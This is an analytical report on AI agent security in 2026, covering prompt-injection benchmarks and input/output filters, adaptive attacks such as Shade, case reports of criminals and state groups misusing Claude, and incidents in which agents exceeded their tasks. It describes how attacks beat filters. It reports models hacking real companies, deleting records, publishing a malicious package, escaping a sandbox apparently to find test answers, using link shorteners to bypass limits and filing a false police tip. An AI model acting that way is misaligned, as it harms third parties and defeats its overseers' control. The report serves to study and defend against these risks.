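Gray Swan, the UK institute, its US counterpart (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and several developers then built a benchmark, a fixed set of attacks to try on new models. The version that Anthropic used in July 2026 had 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they had worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Muse Spark had the lowest rate among other developers' models, at 16.5%.

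Extra attempts helped attackers less than one might expect. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be about 38%. Some scenarios must therefore have been much easier to attack than others, and in the harder ones repeated attempts could all fail.

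Anthropic published these figures and says it evaluated its own models, so it had an interest in the result. The comparison is also uneven. Anthropic switched off its additional safeguards for the Claude models, while the other developers' models ran as the public gets them, possibly with safeguards on, which would make the Claude models look worse. But models that took part in the competitions tend to do badly on the benchmark, because participants tailored their attacks to those models. Anthropic warned that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result was not directly comparable for this reason.

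By September the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Gray Swan ran it. The 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, but both the attacks and the setup had changed. Anthropic now required outside testers to leave on its classifiers for dangerous requests, which sometimes pass a request to an older model. Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0%, and the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had 9.2%. The gap between Claude and its rivals is large enough to remain despite these changes, but a difference of two or three points between models from different reports means little.

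OpenAI's own tests suggest that hijacking is harder to prevent than attacks a user types into the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported a low failure rate for GPT-5.6 on typed attacks and a higher rate on attacks that came through tools and outside content.

### Filters on what comes in and what goes out

A developer can also put checks around the model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting with two such checks, one on what the agent reads and one on what it does.

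The incoming filter scans files, web pages and other tool results before the model receives them. If something looks like a hijacking attempt, the filter attaches a warning to distrust the content and keep to what the user asked for. The model still receives the content, so it can still follow the hijacker's instructions.

The outgoing filter is a second model that evaluates an action before the scaffolding carries it out. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. In the email example, it would receive the worker's request for a summary and the agent's call to forward internal messages to a stranger. It would not receive the newsletter, so the hidden text could not lead it to approve the forwarding.

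With this design, if the agent deletes a file that the user never named, the outgoing filter can't distinguish a name the agent found in a legitimate document from one it made up. Some actions also skip this filter to save time, including reading files and editing those inside the user's project.

Anthropic tested the outgoing filter on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out. The 17% figure is more worrying but less certain, since with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. None of the agents in those 52 cases had been hijacked. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.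 Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode where mistakes would have serious consequences.

Most human review, however, is not careful. Claude Code users accept 93% of approval requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic published in August, in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have cared less than people working on their own files, but the gap is wide, and it weakens the case for relying on confirmation prompts against hijacking. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans in August.

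### The browser test, counted two ways

Anthropic's July report describes a test of the two filters together in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. The attacks came from professional testers. Each environment was one scenario in which the agent always encountered the attack, and the attacker had ten attempts. The agents ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product.

| Model | Successful attempts, no filters | Scenarios with a success, no filters | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
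|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 (62.8%) | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 (55.0%) | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (8.5%) | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 (7.0%) | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Auto mode cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from nearly a third of attempts to one of 1,290. Opus 5 was much harder to hijack even without auto mode, and turning it on stopped the remaining attacks. The test doesn't show which filter stopped the attacks, because Anthropic reported results only with both on or both off. Claude Cowork always runs the incoming filter, so the rates in the columns without filters don't apply to its users.

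How safe a model looks depends on whether successful attacks are counted by attempt or by scenario. The 3.70% for Opus 5 represents about 48 successful attempts, all in the same 11 scenarios, where the attack worked more than 40% of the time. It never worked in the other 118. A user whose task resembles one of the 11 therefore faces a much higher risk than 3.70%. Attackers succeeded against Sonnet 5 in almost as many scenarios as against Opus 5, although their success rate per attempt was about a quarter as high.

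The right measure depends on the attacker. The success rate per attempt suits someone who sends one email to a thousand inboxes, because he gets one attempt at each agent. At 3.70%, he would hijack 37 of them on average if his email did as well as the attacks in the test. For someone who can keep trying to reach one company's agent, the better measure is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, which can only rise as he makes more attempts.

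Few comparisons with other developers' models are possible. When Opus 4.8 came out, VentureBeat noted that other developers did not break down their hijacking results by type of environment in this way.

### Attackers who adapt

A 0% success rate for a fixed set of attacks can be misleading, because attackers change their methods after they fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past it even if it had held up against known attacks. Dziemian and colleagues add that, for some of those defences, the attack success rate had previously been reported as 0%.

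The browser test is open to this objection. Anthropic explained in September that, for a revised version with 110 environments, the testers developed their attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models. The same was probably true in July. If so, the zero for Opus 5 shows that auto mode stops attacks designed for an earlier model, but it is weaker evidence that auto mode would stop attacks designed to beat it and Opus 5 together.

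Anthropic's coding test comes closer to simulating an adaptive attacker. It uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves by practising on the test's 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then makes 200 attempts at each scenario. Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 in September. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts. The incoming filter reduced this to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, as it had without the filter. Anthropic didn't report a result with both the incoming and outgoing filters on.

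Anthropic considers the stronger Shade a stress test that gives the attacker far more help than real attackers have. They usually don't know what the victim has asked the agent to do, and hundreds of failed attempts might attract attention. But they can often buy the same product and practise on it privately, so some of Shade's advantages are realistic.

Some of the successful attacks were against a different model from the one under test. When a request looks like hacking, Anthropic's classifiers can pass it to Opus 4.8, a less capable model that is much easier to hijack. In the test of Fable 5.1, the stronger Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 had answered in every successful case. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. However, the classifiers had probably passed on the requests that looked more dangerous, and Fable 5.1 might not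 have resisted those. A safeguard against deliberate misuse can therefore expose honest users to hijacking if the replacement model is easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode on 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Each scenario ran ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Testing 72 scenarios is too few to rule out a weakness in up to 4% of similar ones, though a true success rate above about 0.4% would be unlikely if the attempts were independent. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem. Later in August, the security researcher Rehberger got past auto mode in most of a handful of runs, using an attack outside the tested set, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is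 Not a Security Boundary*.

### Hijacking outside the laboratory

Dziemian and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly hijacked products already in public use. These demonstrations show that the weakness exists outside specially built test environments, but neither they nor the test results show how often criminals exploit it. A success rate of 2% is the share of attacks that succeed after reaching an agent, and nobody has published a reliable count of how many attacks reach agents.

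Such a count would be hard to make. The competition rewarded attacks that left no trace in the agent's answer, and criminals also have reason to hide theirs. The office worker whose agent forwarded her messages would get a normal summary, and her company would find an email sent from her account with her permissions. A lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that hijacking is rare. Given this uncertainty, Willison looks for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that a successful hijacking would achieve little.

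## Case reports and counts of deliberate misuse

Deliberate misuse leaves a better record than hijacking because the person misusing the agent types instructions into an account, which the developer can search afterwards. Most public knowledge of such misuse therefore comes from developers that banned accounts and published some of what they found. Many of the most detailed reports come from Anthropic, so most of the cases here involve Claude models, but this is not evidence that criminals prefer them.

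### Extortion and espionage in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The agent looked for ways into networks, collected passwords, broke in and helped decide which files to take. It then used victims' financial records to estimate how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. Previously a person had to work out the demand for each victim, so the case supports the argument that agents reduce the work needed to target each additional victim. Anthropic did not report how many victims paid.

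Three months later, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It judged with high confidence that the group behind the campaign was sponsored by the Chinese state. People chose the targets, built the scaffolding and approved the main steps, perhaps four to six times per campaign. Claude Code did the rest, which Anthropic estimated at 80% to 90% of the work, and broke into a small number of the targets. The operators had told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.

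Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, later gave this group 100 out of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale. They attributed the score to the scaffolding, which let the agent move from one stage of an attack to the next without waiting for a person. The group's range of techniques was ordinary, comparable to that of dozens of medium-risk users.

Outside researchers questioned how autonomous the campaign had been. The security researcher Dan Tentler told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Other critics objected that Anthropic had published no server addresses or similar traces for defenders to check. Anthropic reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so people had to check its results.

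The 80% to 90% figure is also hard to interpret. An agent makes thousands of small requests, while a person may make a single decision to attack a ministry. The agent's share of the work can therefore be very high even if the operation would have failed without the person.

### Four intrusions from the 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of its cases involve breaking into computers, and the people behind those cases had little in common.

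One was a Russian-speaking spy whose activity Anthropic considered consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The spy targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Agents researched targets, sent deceptive emails, ran commands on victims' systems and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also checked whether security products had detected the spy's malicious software and, if so, altered it. The spy chose the targets and stepped in mainly to improve the agents' standing instructions. The spy copied mail from at least eight organisations and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system.

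A second set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate copied access tokens for more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

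The affiliates also stole victims' access keys for AI services, which let software use a model at the key owner's expense. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The requests appeared to come from a legitimate customer, so checking customers' identities would not have stopped them.

The third attacker was one politically motivated person who also used stolen keys and targeted European political parties and other organisations. The attacker got into at least 14 of 42 targets and copied between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases, including details of party donors and members. The attacker then combined these with data from older breaches to build a website where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

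Students carried out part of the fourth operation. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes two undergraduates in Hunan, China, who ran groups of agents against about fifty organisations and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026), the operation also yielded more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. A flaw that a model reports may be harmless or may not exist.

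Anthropic concluded that each of these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is plausible, given how many victims one person handled. But case reports have no control group, so nobody knows what the Russian operator, who probably had a state's resources, would have achieved without Claude. The claim is stronger for the activist, who worked alone.

The techniques were familiar, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting flaws that the victims had not fixed. This agrees with Maschmeyer's view that AI makes attackers more efficient but not more inventive. Familiar techniques were still enough to get into 14 of the activist's 42 targets.

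People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and turned it into money. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. An agent's autonomy is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm it will do. Autonomy mainly determines how many victims one person can deal with at once.

Some of the evidence comes from the criminals' own boasts, such as one group's claim that it could control the charging of electric cars at the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic reported this as a claim. Microsoft had already described one of the Russian group's methods in July 2026, which gives that part of the evidence outside support. Anthropic also published technical traces of several operations, which answers one of the complaints about the 2025 espionage report. The articles in CyberScoop and The Next Web mostly retell Anthropic's findings and add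 little independent confirmation.

None of the four operations used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The company credits its safeguards for this. The cases show how much damage people could do with the weaker models that were easier to misuse.

### A dating fraud

These reports focus mainly on computer intrusion, partly because security teams write them. Fraud affects more people directly, and one case in the September report shows how an agent changes the work of committing it.

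A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 invented personas, run by Claude, talking to at least 25,000 people. Users paid for messages and matches once they had used up their allowance. The personas had instructions never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls.

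The studio also hired real people and mixed them in, about one for every three personas. These workers made the live video calls and followed users on social media, which persuaded users that the apps were genuine. A smaller AI model suggested replies for the workers to tap.

Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks. Someone typing one message a minute for eight hours a day would send 6,720 in that time, so the studio would have needed about 350 people working without a day off. This is the clearest published example of Schneier and Raghavan's argument about scammers' lack of time. It also supports their critics, because the agent couldn't prove that somebody was real and the studio still had to pay people for that step.

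Refusals did almost nothing to stop the scheme. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. In a small number of sampled exchanges, including some in which users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model still replied in character. Anthropic did not report how much money users lost, so the case shows how many messages the scheme could send but not what it earned.

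### Propaganda and who saw it

The September report includes nine influence operations (covert attempts to manipulate public debate). Anthropic rated their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content that stays within a single community on one platform) to six. Across five of the nine, reach depended little on how much content an operation produced.

| Operation, as Anthropic described it | What it produced | Reach |
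|---|---|---|
| One person in Kenya posing as grassroots supporters | Posts in batches of 50 | One |
| An advertising agency in France working for paying clients | 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| A technology company in Istanbul targeting Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| One person in Bangladesh using 29 Claude accounts | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
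| A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Daily content for a radio station | Four |

The French agency's network published in about 20 languages, but most of its articles drew little visible response. Although Claude made the material easier to write, the agency still lacked an audience. The Russian operation had the widest reach of the five because it already had a radio station with listeners. The Istanbul company's own software recorded millions of views for one politician, but it was designed to inflate views, and Anthropic could not verify the figure.

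Low reach is only limited evidence that AI propaganda fails. Anthropic sees operations while they are still being prepared, and it stopped several before they could build a following. It also can't follow the material after the operator posts it elsewhere. Outside investigators filled some gaps. The research project All Eyes on Wagner told Anthropic about the radio operation, and OpenAI passed on the lead in Kenya.

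An operation can also be dangerous without reaching many people. A sixth operation, which Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, scored only two. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist and then hold live conversations with his contacts in his name. They also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran, who could be imprisoned if the profiles reached the authorities.

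### Surveillance

In the surveillance cases, the person directing the agent often worked for a state or one of its contractors. Anthropic reported that a single consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, used Claude to build a monitoring system for the country's intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can produce a dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes the dossiers. The finished system uses models that run on local computers, so banning the consultant's account did not shut it down.

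In this case the agent replaced programmers, but in others it replaced analysts or translators. One operator, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese government, used Claude to try to recruit informants among people in Syria with possible access to Uyghur military units. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies during the conversation. Anthropic judged with low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security, a much weaker attribution than the one in the 2025 espionage case.

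Claude's refusals were inconsistent. It refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a Chinese police operation, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. It also refused openly worded profiling requests from two Iranian security units, but helped with much of the software they used for profiling. Tests such as AgentHarm, which are built on openly harmful requests, would tend to miss the second failure.

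The operator's purpose is uncertain in some cases. The September report describes five biology projects that could have harmful as well as medical uses. Anthropic withheld the institutions' names and, as The Next Web noted, did not assert that the scientists meant harm. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Counting all of them as misuse would be wrong, though the users had broken Anthropic's rules on where people may use Claude.

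### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

The hardest case to classify is one in which Anthropic was the target. Cathedral is a start-up that sells AI security tools to the US government and companies, and its founders include former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office. In October 2026, Cathedral told Anthropic that its own agents had entered some of Anthropic's internal systems. The agents got in through another company's business software in under 12 hours, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*.

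凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Washington Post, includes both Cathedral's and Anthropic's accounts of what was accessed. Cathedral's draft report listed meeting notes, salary and job-offer details, and staff messages about advanced models among the data the startup had reached. Anthropic confirmed access to limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customers' contact details and basic account records. It said the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its AI systems' code or the models' parameters.

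Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for security flaws and pays them for useful reports, so it had some permission. Anthropic accused it of not fully following the programme's rules and of not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

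The case is difficult partly because the flaw was in an outside supplier's product, which several other companies also used. Anthropic can invite people to attack its own systems, but that invitation doesn't by itself authorize attacks on the supplier's software.

The other question is when the researchers should have stopped. Opening one record can be enough to prove that a flaw exposes data, but an agent can read all the exposed records in seconds, perhaps before the researcher knows what they contain. A complete log of the agents' tool calls would show how much they opened after confirming the flaw, and would also let readers check Anthropic's complaint about disclosure.

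Both companies had an interest in how the episode was presented. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, and described its findings as a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the implications for national security. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into its own software, so the 12 hours probably cover only the route that worked. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity and it had cut off access the same day, before Cathedral reported anything. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Washington Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

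A bounty payment would not have proved that the work was legitimate. According to Anthropic, one of the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from the bounty programmes of two companies that it had also broken into and extorted.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Cases like these are vivid but rare, and Anthropic warned that its examples "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues took a wider view, analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave 13,873 observations.

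Most of the work came before a break-in. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malicious software, and nearly 65% used it to make files or code harder to recognise. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. In that step, which was central to the 2025 espionage campaign, the attacker must make decisions about an unfamiliar system while defenders may be watching.

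Eighty per cent of the accounts had used Claude Code, but some of these people may have used it only to write programs, not to have an agent carry out attacks. Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk between users of the coding agent, the chatbot and the API. The level of risk depended more on what people asked for than on which product they used.

The study's most quoted result is that the share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The score runs from 0 to 100 and adds together the person's apparent threat, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score well above zero without any known victim. Guru and colleagues say the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so the rise doesn't show that damage increased.

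Better detection could also explain some of the rise, as they acknowledge. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a model in each half of the year and that 300 of them are high-risk both times. If the developer catches a tenth of each group in the first half, it bans 100 people, and 30% are high-risk. If it then learns to catch a quarter of the high-risk group but still only a tenth of the rest, it bans 145 people, and 52% are high-risk, even though the criminals' behaviour has not changed.

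The accounts were not a random sample either, because Anthropic chose those whose activity it knew enough about to classify. Someone who spends weeks inside a victim's network gives investigators more to describe than someone who asks for one script and leaves. Detection may not be the whole explanation, though. Between the two halves, techniques that imply the attacker is already inside a system, such as looking up a victim's user accounts, became more common, while building tools and sending deceptive emails became less common. The September cases are consistent with this shift, but they come from the same investigators.

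The study is most useful for questioning how defenders judge an attacker. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. The number of techniques an account used was an equally weak guide to risk, and the median was 16 in both halves of the year. The 54 accounts that moved through networks had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of that gap may come from the scoring method, because Anthropic treats such activity as especially dangerous.

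### Official warnings and Japan's breach reports

Government agencies hear from victims, so they can learn of attacks that used any developer's model. What they publish is much less detailed.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, though the agency did not give a number. The agency attributed the rise to freely available scaffolding, originally written for authorised security tests, which attackers combine with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. It had seen no new kinds of weakness and thought good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

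On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had targeted organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement, since at least October. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau named neither victims nor culprits. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The two statements show that such attacks are happening in several sectors, but they do not give enough information to calculate a rate.

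ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) gives one measure of how widely the tools have spread. It cites a count of 8,427 control pages that were visible on the internet between June and late November for the free testing tool at the centre of the FBI's warning. About 90% first appeared after 8 October, when the tool disappeared from GitHub, so its removal clearly did not stop people from using it. Some of the pages belong to researchers and authorised testers, but the count doesn't show what share.

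Japan has published the most detailed figures. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the privacy regulator, 個人情報保護委員会. Its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives monthly totals for leaks caused by unauthorised access. There were 166 reports in April, 235 in August, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in those 16 days. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 for the previous financial year.

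*Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, says that AI tools powered many of the attacks. That may well be true, given the timing of the British and American warnings, but the regulator's table does not separate attacks that used AI from others. Part of the fivefold jump within weeks could also come from a few break-ins at suppliers with many clients, because a supplier and its client may both report the same incident. The table also undercounts incidents, because it leaves out banks and telecommunications companies, which report elsewhere. The headline figure of 260 million people is about twice Japan's population because someone whose data leaked three times is counted three times.

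### Who is missing from the record

A developer can investigate only the accounts on its own service. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that skilled attackers may choose open-weight models or another supplier to avoid monitoring. If so, Anthropic's figures would understate misuse by the most capable groups.

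Google described such a case in November 2025. A group that it linked to the Russian government had attacked targets in Ukraine with malware that, while running, queried an open-weight model from Alibaba for commands. An outside hosting service ran the model, so Alibaba had no user account to ban. The hosting service could have noticed the requests, but a group that ran the model on its own computers would leave no record with any AI company. The British agency's mention of cheap open models suggests that this gap in the records is growing.

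Counts also depend on the unit. The largest operation in Anthropic's September report was an attempt to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model, which Anthropic attributed to people affiliated with Alibaba. It involved more than 151 million exchanges in about three months, over 60 times the number of dating personas' messages. A count by traffic would therefore make misuse of Claude mostly a commercial dispute between AI companies, even though the dating apps and the system in Mali would rank first by the number of people deceived or spied on.

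Hardly any of these numbers are reported with a total for comparison. The study doesn't report how many people use Claude for security work, so the 832 accounts could be a large or a tiny share of them. In October 2025, OpenAI roughly estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. But that estimate compares numbers of uses, and one successful scammer can reach thousands of people.

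Victims' records could eventually give a better count, because they don't depend on which model the attacker used. Investigators would need to record in every case whether an agent took part, and on what evidence. According to Martin, the National Cyber Security Centre finds current attack tools noisy and therefore easy to detect, which helps investigators, but warns that future tools may be built for stealth. If that happens, the number of recognised AI attacks could fall while the real number rises.

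## Incident reports and the limits set on an agent's actions

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' computers without being told to. The agents had legitimate tasks, mostly in safety tests, and went beyond them. The reports help in judging the limits people put on agents, because they often describe which limits were missing.

### Four intrusions during security tests

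Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability partly with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden data. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had attacked real organisations during exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September.

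In all four incidents, the instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which computers were part of the exercise. Anthropic had switched off the blocks on hacking that its public products have, because it wanted to measure raw ability. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

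| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abandon a task it couldn't complete | Mostly treated the systems as part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
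| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

None of the victims raised the alarm. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and the next day found the first three cases, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. The Opus 4.6 intrusion happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed some runs with internet access. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

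Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had good reason to think everything they reached was simulated. For the September assessment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its run and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now also blames reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the task continue, and a willingness to cause harm to finish it.

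The later explanation is better supported, although nearly all the evidence for it comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. The evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate independently. The research model stopped the attack, but this is less reassuring than it first appeared because the model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

### Similar cases elsewhere

In OpenAI's case, the models escaped a closed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they broke into several outside computers over five days to reach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

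Meta's case was more like Anthropic's. A testing partner's error gave a model unintended internet access, according to CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta said the model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, the first known case of its kind for Google.

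The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute no longer enables internet access by default.

Hacking exercises are an unusual setting because they reward persistence and because testers run them thousands of times. Anthropic thinks intrusions like these are unlikely in ordinary use, but its models have also overstepped on everyday web tasks.

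### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the police tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms.

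The harm was small because the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police criticised the delay.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, some on US government websites. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that all the cases had minimal impact and notified each government agency involved. It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour.

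Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that a model which can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip doesn't fit this description well, since no restriction stood in the way and the model's instructions didn't forbid it.

### Permissions and stated scope

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* had already proposed most of the limits that could apply here. It recommended restricting an agent's possible actions, requiring approval for important ones, keeping its activity visible, monitoring it automatically and making sure someone can stop it.

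The narrowest permissions give an agent only the accounts, files and actions that its task needs. Software can enforce these limits, or the instructions can state them and rely on the model to comply. If Haiku 4.5's browser had been unable to submit forms, the model could not have sent the tip, whatever its instructions said. A list of forbidden actions covers only what its author thought of. A list of permitted actions is safer, but it will also block harmless actions that nobody thought to include.

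Clearer instructions would probably have prevented some of the intrusions. Opus 4.7 treated the real company as a permitted target because it could reach the company from the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to list the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas a model told that it has no access may explain away what it finds.

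Enforced permissions can have gaps too. In the October cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetched web pages for it.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a computing environment that blocks all outside connections except those the work requires. Anthropic believes a working sandbox would have prevented all four of its intrusions. It would not have helped with the police tip, because that task required access to live websites. OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox that was supposed to be closed, so having one isn't enough.

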